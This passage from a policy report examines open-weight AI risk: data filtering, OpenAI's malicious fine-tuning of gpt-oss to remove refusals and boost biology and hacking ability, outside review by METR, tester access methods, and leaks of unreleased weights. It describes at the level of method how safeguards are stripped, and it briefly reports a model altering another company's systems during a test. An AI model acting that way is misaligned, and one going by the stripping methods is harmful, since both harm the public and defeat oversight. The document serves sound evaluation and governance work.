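O'Brien's team found a more basic limit to filtering. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats effectively when the prompt included a text that contained the answer, such as a textbook or a scientific paper. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, or when its user already has the right document. Finding that document takes some expertise, and a model that knows nothing of the field may search badly, as human novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Representation rerouting, which had the highest unlearning score in Che's study, stopped models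 from using supplied documents, but it did not withstand tampering. Testers should therefore test a filtered model against attackers who supply their own documents and attackers who connect it to a search tool.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The evidence Casper and colleagues review suggests that its effects last when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target a niche topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

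A developer that relies on filtering training data may not learn that the filter failed until the end of a long training run. It may then have to retrain the model from scratch, with most of the budget already spent. Testing the filter on small models first would be much cheaper, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need more extensive filtering.

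## Training the model to be as dangerous as possible before release

An attacker who has removed a model's refusals can use whatever dangerous knowledge it already has. With enough money, he can also add dangerous knowledge and skills by training it further. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous such training could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers made one copy of the model as dangerous as they could in biology and another in hacking, then compared both with other models. They kept the trained copies private and published only an outline of the method, to limit what attackers could learn from it.

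### An attacker with millions of dollars

The simulated attacker has technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget (at least $1 million), and can collect data on dangerous subjects. He can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so he starts from the published weights. To represent the most capable potential attackers, the team used OpenAI's best in-house methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually becomes more likely to do what scored well. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss this way on a broad range of tasks, so the team expected gains in particular fields but no large gain in general ability.

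The computing cost of the final training run alone would not stop this attacker from training his own model. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that comes to $6.3 million, which a seven-figure budget could cover. He would more likely lack the staff, the data and the money for the failed experiments that come before a successful run. A government may have all of these, in which case it has less need of gpt-oss.

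Wallace and colleagues do not report what their training runs cost, and OpenAI's model card left cost estimates for later. Outsiders therefore know roughly how large the assumed attacker's budget was, but not how much of it the testers spent.

### Refusals and biology

The team first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and after some adjustments to the settings, the model did as well as before on GPQA, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates. A well-equipped attacker can apparently avoid the loss of general knowledge that Dombrowski's team saw after fine-tuning, so developers shouldn't count on that loss as protection.

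The researchers tested this compliant version separately from the one they later trained in biology, which helped them distinguish what gpt-oss refused to do from what it couldn't do. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts.

In the second stage, the team trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, using biology questions, material made with experts, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. They added those exercises because gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at this task in early experiments. The table shows how the finished copy did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. Some of the expert scores are those reached by the best fifth of experts, while the one for practical knowledge is based on the answers most experts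 chose.

| Test | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

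OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, so that refusals would not affect the comparison of abilities.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on pathogens, laboratory methods, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the trained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with browsing. Two other open models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the trained gpt-oss.

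On OpenAI's own tests, the trained gpt-oss matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and scored slightly higher than R1-0528 on published procedures. On unpublished procedures, both the trained and the original gpt-oss beat all three rival open models by more than chance would explain. Publishing the model therefore probably added to what open models could already do, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

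OpenAI's researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither takes millions of dollars, and the expensive part of the training seems to have added relatively little. This suggests that gpt-oss did not have much hidden ability in biology, but also that a skilled developer on a small budget could achieve much of the same improvement.

### Hacking

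The team trained and tested gpt-oss in hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into software or crack a code to find a hidden string of characters. They trained the model on 264 competition challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could type commands on a computer with security tools installed and browse the web, except for sites with the solutions.

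The training raised scores on professional challenges slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. They stayed below o3's, by 3 percentage points according to OpenAI's model card. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on successful attempts by a stronger model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points.

They then tested the model on five simulated networks, where an attack required chaining several steps. Four of the networks were rated easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but the model card, which covers the release version, reports none.

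In biology, the team had gained most from removing refusals and adding a browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original gpt-oss never refused the tasks, and the trained copy didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. Browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or dropped promising approaches too early.

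A failed attempt to make a model more dangerous is hard to interpret, because gpt-oss may have had no further capability or the training may have failed to bring it out. The biology result is easier to trust in this respect, since scores there rose substantially, which shows that the method could change the model. For hacking, the best evidence that the weakness was real is that several methods failed and that o3 couldn't complete the simulated attacks either. It would have helped to run the same training on a model known to have hidden hacking skills and check that it brought them out.

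### What 367 tries means

An attacker can let a model fail many times if one success is enough. The researchers therefore estimated how many tries gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted a curve to their results:

share solved after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single try, and α measures how much further tries add. If α is 1, the tries are independent. If α is below 1, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further try adds less.

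The paper gives the result, 367 tries, but not the fitted values of p and α. Invented values of 7% for p and 0.5 for α lead to nearly the same answer. If the tries were independent, a 7% chance of success on each would be enough to solve 75% of the challenges in 20 tries. With α at 0.5, 20 tries are worth only about 4.5 independent ones (the square root of 20), and reaching 75% takes about 365 tries.

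The estimate is rough, and Wallace and colleagues call it naive. OpenAI's model card describes 16 tries per challenge. If the team fitted the curve to those, 367 is about 23 times as many tries as the data covers. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If a third of the challenges are too hard for it, no number of tries will get it to 75%. But an attacker who studies each failure and changes his approach may need far fewer than 367 tries.

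The paper is also inconsistent. According to a chart caption, the level of human professionals is 50%, and matching it takes hundreds of tries. But under the formula, a curve that reaches 75% at 367 tries must reach 50% by try 184 if α is no greater than 1.

Several hundred tries are practical when they are cheap, private and easy to check. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If each try took half an hour at an assumed $5 per chip-hour, 367 tries would cost about $920. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a well-resourced group searching open-source code for vulnerabilities on its own machines, where nobody else sees the failures. They think the need for so many tries would deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden on a live system, because failed attacks can trigger alarms. That deterrent is weaker when the attacker can install the target's software himself,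 because he can fail on his own copy and approach the real system only once he has an attack that works.

Repeated tries help much less in biology than in hacking, where finding a hidden string of characters confirms at once that an attempt has succeeded. Someone who asks a model the same laboratory question 367 times still has to work out which answer is right. The team had many copies of the model vote on multiple-choice biology questions, but the scores did not improve.

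### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's argument for release had two parts. First, the trained copies mostly scored below o3, which was itself below "High", so they were below "High" too. Second, other open models already came close in biology, so the marginal risk of release was small. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR conference version, they instead wrote that the results had led them to believe the net new harm was limited, a narrower claim that the evidence supports better.

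The first part depends on how far o3 was below "High", which OpenAI has not made public. METR pointed out that o3 already beat expert baselines on three of four biology tests. OpenAI was also already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as "High" in biology. If o3 was only slightly below the threshold, even a small testing error could have hidden that a model matching o3 on SecureBio's tests was above it. There were several reasons to think the tests had underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

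One limitation was the small amount of training data, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge was incomplete. The hacking set, for example, had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no real, previously unknown software flaws. A group with better data might have made the model more dangerous. In biology, though, OpenAI had material that few attackers could match, including data it had used to train its own research tools, and assembling some of it took more expertise than a novice would have. The study may therefore overestimate the danger from an ordinary attacker.

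The model also had simple tools, either a browser or a command line. The researchers mention earlier work in which AI agents did better when they could track their progress and delegate tasks to other agents. OpenAI answered that the more elaborate setups it tried had achieved little, so it expected little from extending them to every test. That is a fair reason not to repeat those experiments, but it doesn't cover designs the team never tried. Such designs matter particularly for hacking, because better tools could address the poor time management and abandoned attempts that held gpt-oss back.

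The team also didn't restore the documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. The company had filtered out hazardous material, especially on biological weapons, and had roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues accept that restoring the filtered documents might have made the model more capable, but they compare it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Once both models had been trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. The researchers conclude that attackers may not gain much quickly from extra biology training.

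That comparison concerns the halved sources. It gives little evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI removed altogether, the ones an attacker would most want to restore. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) provides some evidence from another kind of model that filtering can be undone. It tested Evo 2, which learns from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and found that fine-tuning could restore harmful abilities despite the filtering, and that the model's internal activations contained useful information even without fine-tuning. A language model may behave differently, but OpenAI could have tested this directly by training a copy on the documents it had removed.

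It is less clear how the choice of checkpoint affected the result. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, and the team attacked one from shortly before the end. They say it was about as capable as the final version, though further training could have made the released model slightly stronger or weaker. The model card, which uses the release version, ranks o3 first even on the practical-knowledge test where the paper puts the trained copy one point ahead. That one-point difference is well within the noise and doesn't affect the conclusion here. But a developer whose model is close to a threshold should freeze the weights before testing and test those exact weights.

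By contrast, the comparison with rival open models made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, because the researchers did not train the rivals to be dangerous and tested most of them without a browser. They tried to compensate by using jailbreaks on models that refused, and by testing Perplexity Deep Research, which appears to be a version of DeepSeek's R1 adapted for web searches. Wallace and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to retrain every rival, and that since most differences in training and testing favoured gpt-oss, a rival that still did better was probably more capable. This is a good answer, because if Kimi K2 could match the trained gpt-oss without special training, a trained Kimi K2 might well have surpassed it.

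The comparison with o3 had the opposite flaw. Attackers in 2025 could use only the hosted version of o3, not the one that never refused. The researchers used the unrestricted version to approximate what attackers could get from the hosted one through jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful question into harmless ones, and they call this an upper bound. A model that falls below that bound could still give attackers more help than they were actually getting.

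On biology, the case for releasing gpt-oss is still fairly strong despite these limits, because comparable open models already existed and the main unfairness in the comparison with them made gpt-oss look more dangerous. OpenAI's claim that no one in its threat model could bring gpt-oss up to "High" was plausible, but several untested methods could have raised the scores, and nobody outside the company knew how large an increase would have mattered.

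### Why "below o3" belonged to 2025

OpenAI could use o3 as a yardstick because it was near the frontier and, in the company's judgement, below "High". It is no longer near the frontier. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the science test, o3 scored 83.3% in OpenAI's model card. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists six open-weight models from July 2026 or earlier with scores between 86.7% and 91.1%. Different companies may have run the test differently, and it measures general science, so these scores don't show that the newer models are more dangerous. But they suggest that many open models would now fail a rule requiring them to stay below o3.

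If a new model scores above o3, comparing the two doesn't show whether the new model is still below the "High" threshold or far above it. The developer could compare it with a newer closed model instead, but a score below that model's is reassuring only if that model is itself below the threshold. ChatGPT Agent already failed to meet that condition in July 2025. Comparing the new model with a fixed level of performance on particular tasks would avoid this problem.

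The findings on hacking became outdated even faster. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the best models were still well below the level of expert offensive researchers. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance.

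Open models have improved as well. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that K3 completed a simulated network attack. AISI and CAISI did not use OpenAI's five networks, so the result can't be compared directly with the 0% that every model scored in 2025. K3 remained far behind the best closed models at taking control of Chrome's JavaScript engine. It succeeded in none of the 41 tasks that required this, while the strongest models in the comparison succeeded in 20 on average.

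### Later releases

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The closest known successor to OpenAI's study is by Thinking Machines, which released its Inkling model in July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small two weeks later. The company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It concluded that these versions gave attackers no new help and were comparable to existing open models.

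This resembles the first stage of OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines describes no further training to make the models better at biology or hacking, and it reports no scores or attacker's budget. The missing stage may matter little if Inkling responds to training as gpt-oss did in biology, where most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But Inkling has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. It also accepts images, while gpt-oss handles only text, which OpenAI considered a limit on its usefulness in a laboratory. The results for gpt-oss are therefore a poor substitute for training Inkling itself.

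Thinking Machines also based its decision mainly on whether Inkling would add to the risk from existing open models. Its main reason was that comparable or stronger models in these fields were already available for download, and it considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. Unlike OpenAI, it did not claim that its altered models stayed below a fixed level of danger.

No comparable developer study is known for Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Glimmer or Mistral Large 4, though any of these companies may have tested its model privately. For K3, the assessment by the two government institutes fills part of the gap. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, so refusals did not lower its results in those tests. But testing a model as released can't show how much more capable it would become after a million dollars'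 worth of further training.

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 for use on people's own machines, has 30 billion weights, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A small model usually knows less, but it is much cheaper to retrain, for attackers and testers alike. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach "High". A company like Meta could repeat OpenAI's study on a model of this size for a fraction of what it would cost with Inkling or Kimi K3.

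## What outside reviewers can change before release

OpenAI designed, ran and judged its own attack on gpt-oss, a model it wanted to release. Outsiders can check such work in three ways. In a method review, they read the developer's plans and early results and suggest better experiments. In pre-release testing, they run their own experiments on the unreleased model. In post-release testing, they download the public weights and test those. A method review can improve the evidence, and pre-release testing can also give the developer a reason to withhold the model. After release, test results can only affect how people use the model, how they prepare for its misuse and what the developer does next.

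### METR's review of the gpt-oss study

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had first tried malicious fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's model card, they also had one hour to question the researchers.

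The reviewers saw the o4-mini results first, so OpenAI could still change the gpt-oss experiments in response to their advice. But if the training affected gpt-oss differently, the reviewers had no way to notice.

OpenAI also limited what METR could suggest. A recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, add a test or help draw out dangerous capability, and be feasible within 14 business days using data the company could get. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model's help could take months, so it would not have qualified. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to publish the weights, or about attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights, which people with far less skill could download.

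METR made 17 recommendations. Seven were about elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do), six were proposals for further tests, three were requests for information and one was a suggested safeguard. METR marked six of the 17 as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, the test on published laboratory procedures | Fixed a version that had overstated performance and retested all models |
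| Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which o3 had inserted mistakes |
| Show how biology and hacking scores rise with more computing per question | Published this for one test |
| State the computing power, expertise and data of attackers with few resources | Described its assumed attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a copy trained only to stop refusing |
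| Explain what makes a model "High" and why ProtocolQA counts | Explained the purpose of ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria |

Some of this advice changed the study considerably. In response to the doubts about ProtocolQA, OpenAI also built the test on unpublished procedures, so that a model could not have memorised the answers from the web. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each.

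OpenAI might have made some of these changes anyway, since Wallace and colleagues say the exercises in spotting mistakes came from their own early experiments. By METR's count, the company adopted five of the seven recommendations for improving elicitation but only two of the six for further tests.

METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the adoptions in METR's table add up to 8. The difference may be the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR counts as only partly addressed. In its model card, OpenAI gives no separate total for METR. It says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones must have come from them.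 OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests.

The totals also count a clarifying edit the same as a new laboratory test. According to the model card, OpenAI added charts for both biology and hacking that show how scores rise with repeated tries. METR found such charts for only one test but still counted the recommendation as implemented.

### The dispute over thresholds

METR asked what would make OpenAI classify a model as "High", such as which expert scores the model would have to beat. Since o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, the classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

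When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which implies that it set them before seeing the results. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them.

There are good reasons not to let a single score decide whether a model is released. The earlier version of ProtocolQA made models look better at laboratory work than they were, so a company bound by its results might have withheld a harmless model. OpenAI's written policy combines test results with overall judgement, so its two replies to METR don't necessarily conflict. But outsiders can't tell how much the thresholds constrained the decision.

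METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds but show them to the public or to reviewers before testing begins. OpenAI could have shown METR its thresholds in confidence, since METR had already signed a nondisclosure agreement. Because it did not, METR could judge how well OpenAI had measured the danger, but not whether the results should have stopped the release.

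### Testing the unreleased model

SecureBio went further than METR and tested the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss itself. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio used biological design problems and multi-step tasks as well as the fixed questions described earlier, and its staff looked for dangerous behaviour by hand. Testers with this access can find a danger that the developer never thought to measure, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

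Z.AI gave outsiders a similar opportunity in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced that GLM-5.3 was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that security partners vetted by Z.AI took part in the evaluation, and that the company then published the weights. Z.AI also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, which indicate how capable the model is but don't show what the partners found or whether Z.AI changed anything as a result.

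### Testing after anyone can download the model

GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, came out on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished assessing it 22 days later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AISI, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

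The testing company Irregular reached a similar conclusion but found GLM-5.2 less reliable. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in a set that required long chains of steps. It often completed the early stages of an attack but then failed to build on them. Someone with the skill to take over at that point might still find it useful.

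SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested what GLM-5.2 could do and whether it would refuse harmful requests. SaferAI placed the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the hacking tasks or any of the biology tasks, the latter of which had both harmless and harmful uses. The lack of refusals matters to companies that offer the model to customers. It matters less for deliberate misuse because, as CAISI points out, users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

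These evaluations came too late to affect the release of GLM-5.2, but they could help defenders decide how quickly to repair their systems and give developers of later models a baseline for judging marginal risk. They might also persuade a developer to be more careful next time. About two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It attributed the delay to the new model's abilities, and it is unclear whether outside tests of GLM-5.2 influenced the decision.

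### Does the US government's review cover open weights?

The US government runs a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The White House order that created it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It does not exclude open-weight models and never mentions open weights, although MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wrote that the review "apparently excludes" them.

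The framework that officials wrote to carry out the order reportedly excludes open models. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. People briefed at White House meetings said that it defines a covered model as closed-source, and that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Three people familiar with the policy also described the exclusion to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The last two reports may share some sources, since both followed the same day's meetings. The exclusion is probable, but no public primary document confirms it.

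Officials told companies at the time that they were considering extending the framework to open weights, as Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026). As of early December 2026, no extension is known. In September, six companies, including Meta and OpenAI, signed a separate voluntary accord. They have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) explains that the auditors will assess whether a company's internal controls work. A company could pass such an audit even if no outsider had tested the model it was about to publish.

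The order calls for a test of hacking ability, which a model keeps after its safeguards are removed. This is a better reason to include open models than MacCarthy's, which is that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. Both reasons answer the argument that open models should be left out because testing their safeguards is pointless when anyone can remove them.

The framework's reliance on voluntary cooperation is a stronger reason to leave out Chinese models, but it doesn't justify exempting American developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the policy adviser Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). MacCarthy notes that Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported definition,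 the government could review 1.1 if it was capable enough, but not 1.2.

### What gives a review influence

CAISI's 22 days suggest that a month is enough to measure what a finished model can do. Malicious fine-tuning may take longer, and the developer also needs time to act on the results. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days allowed useful repairs but ruled out slower experiments. Reviewers would have more influence if the developer consulted them on the method during training, then let them test the frozen weights before it set a release date.

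Testers can most easily be independent of a developer after release. Z.AI could not choose who tested GLM-5.2 or what they published, while METR depended on OpenAI for its evidence. But independent testers can have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, though the British institute and Irregular reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which makes CAISI's findings more credible.

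METR's account appeared on 23 October 2025, 11 weeks after OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the deleted reference concerned OpenAI's response on the threshold criteria, the one urgent matter still unresolved, so readers lost evidence where they most needed it. Reviewers should be able to publish their main conclusions by the day of release, even if they have to leave out dangerous details. The public will learn even less from the US government's review. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that customers will not learn which tests officials ran or what counted as a pass.

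METR could not delay the release. A developer could give its reviewers limited power to do so by agreeing not to publish the weights while an urgent recommendation is unresolved, perhaps for up to 30 days. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to show METR its thresholds or wait. If the thresholds already existed, showing them would have taken very little effort. The rule would give the developer a reason to pick lenient reviewers, so someone else should choose them.

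The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes legal protection for AI companies that cooperate on security. In exchange, the companies would regularly release open-weight models once those models pass independent risk evaluations. Evaluators could delay the release of a dangerous model, although a promised schedule would pressure them to approve it.

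## Giving unreleased weights to outsiders, and the record of leaks

Outside testers need some form of access to an open-weight model's weights to retrain and edit it before release, when the developer may still decide not to publish them. If a tester's copy leaks, the model has effectively been released, whatever the developer decides.

Developers mostly avoid this risk by not giving testers the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes current third-party evaluations as typically black-box, meaning that testers send a model inputs and see only its outputs. Such tests miss the attacks that matter most once the weights are public, but a developer can let testers try many of those attacks without giving them a copy of the weights.

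### Five forms of access

| Form of access | Tests it allows | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | Jailbreaks, and questions to a version without refusals | Access keys and harmful answers |
| Hosted fine-tuning service | Malicious fine-tuning with the tester's own data | Training data and methods that worked |
| Work on the developer's premises | Nearly any test, on the developer's machines | Notes, and possibly a smuggled copy |
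| Locked-down remote machine | Tests that both sides approve and the machine can run | The weights, if the protection fails |
| Copy handed over | Any test, on the tester's machines | The weights |

A developer can use a hosted interface to let testers question a version of the model that never refuses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that this gives a better idea of the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities. But testers can't find out how much training it would take to strip the refusals from the released version, or to restore knowledge that the developer filtered out. The weights stay on the developer's servers, so most leaks would be limited. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of someone accidentally posting an access key in public.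 Strangers could then question the unreleased model, but only until the developer cancelled the key.

Some interfaces also show the probability the model gave to each possible next word. These probabilities make estimates of capability more precise, but Charnock's team warns that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and design. That is a serious loss for a company that keeps its model secret, but it hardly matters if the company will publish the whole model a few weeks later. Advice written for closed models therefore overstates this risk for open-weight models.

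With a hosted fine-tuning service, testers supply the examples and the developer's machines do the training, so testers can try malicious fine-tuning without receiving the weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors would need more customisable interfaces than OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5. Testers limited to one method and a few settings could easily miss an attack that works.

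A more flexible interface could let testers run almost any operation on the weights without receiving them, but some results reveal the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* warns that testers might reconstruct weights if they could see them multiplied by the activations that feed into them. To avoid this, the developer can give testers a mock model to experiment on, then run their finished tests on the real one. If the developer has released open-weight models before, the latest one is a good mock model because testers can already download it.

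Testers who work on the developer's premises can have full access to the weights in a secure room. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* prefers this arrangement and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites in person. The paper calls it currently unfeasible, mainly because governments may treat foreign inspectors as spies and no international body oversees AI. Those objections apply to compulsory inspections across borders, and a company can still invite testers voluntarily, as the paper recommends. However, the company can watch which attacks visiting testers try, which makes it harder to keep an attack secret from the people who built the defences.

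A locked-down remote machine lets outsiders test a model without travelling. One kind uses a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AISI and Anthropic. The enclave held both the model and AISI's biology questions, and issued certificates proving that it had run only code both sides had approved. Neither side could see what the other had put in. After setup, the test took less than two hours. However, the questions were public, and the model was GPT-2, a small public model used in place of a secret one.

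It is uncertain how far this method can scale. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) called it impractical to run all of a large model's fine-tuning or question-answering inside such hardware, because memory is limited and processing is slower. *Double Blind Evals* (November 2026), by researchers from Google, OpenMined and other organisations, reports a pilot with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100. The pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model, but the researchers tested only the model's answers to a private set of prompts, which is far less demanding than fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights. Enclaves are therefore more useful for keeping dangerous test questions secret than for simulating an attacker who retrains the model.

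A developer can also protect weights on a remote machine by limiting how fast data can leave it. At an assumed limit of 10 megabits per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 14 days, long enough for someone to notice. A 30-billion-weight model compressed to 4 bits per weight is only 15 gigabytes and could be copied in under three and a half hours. The limit is therefore much weaker protection for the small models that most people can run.

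Testers who receive their own copy of the weights can do everything the attacker can, at their own pace and without the developer watching. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce a system from scratch. Testers who hold the weights already have the system, so they don't need to reproduce it.

For most open-weight models, a flexible fine-tuning service, with visits for tests the service can't handle, would give outside testers most of what a copy of the weights would, provided they had enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. A tester might spend that week getting the fine-tuning to work. The developer could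 help by sharing its own training code, but that code would usually stay secret after release, so a leak of it would harm the company in a way that releasing the model would not.

### Copies that got out

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. It approved applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported. They included academics, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. About a week after the models were offered, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model.

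In *Loose Lips*, Al-Sibai inferred that the leaker had probably received early access, but nobody has confirmed who it was. By the time Meta asked websites to take the files down, copies were spreading through file-sharing networks. In a June letter published by Hawley (2023), US senators asked the company how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse.

In January 2024, a language model called "miqu" appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, had confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers leaked it. In his post, dated 31 January and reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), Mensch described miqu as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and distributed "quite openly" to start working with a few customers quickly. It is unclear how long the customer had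 held its copy.

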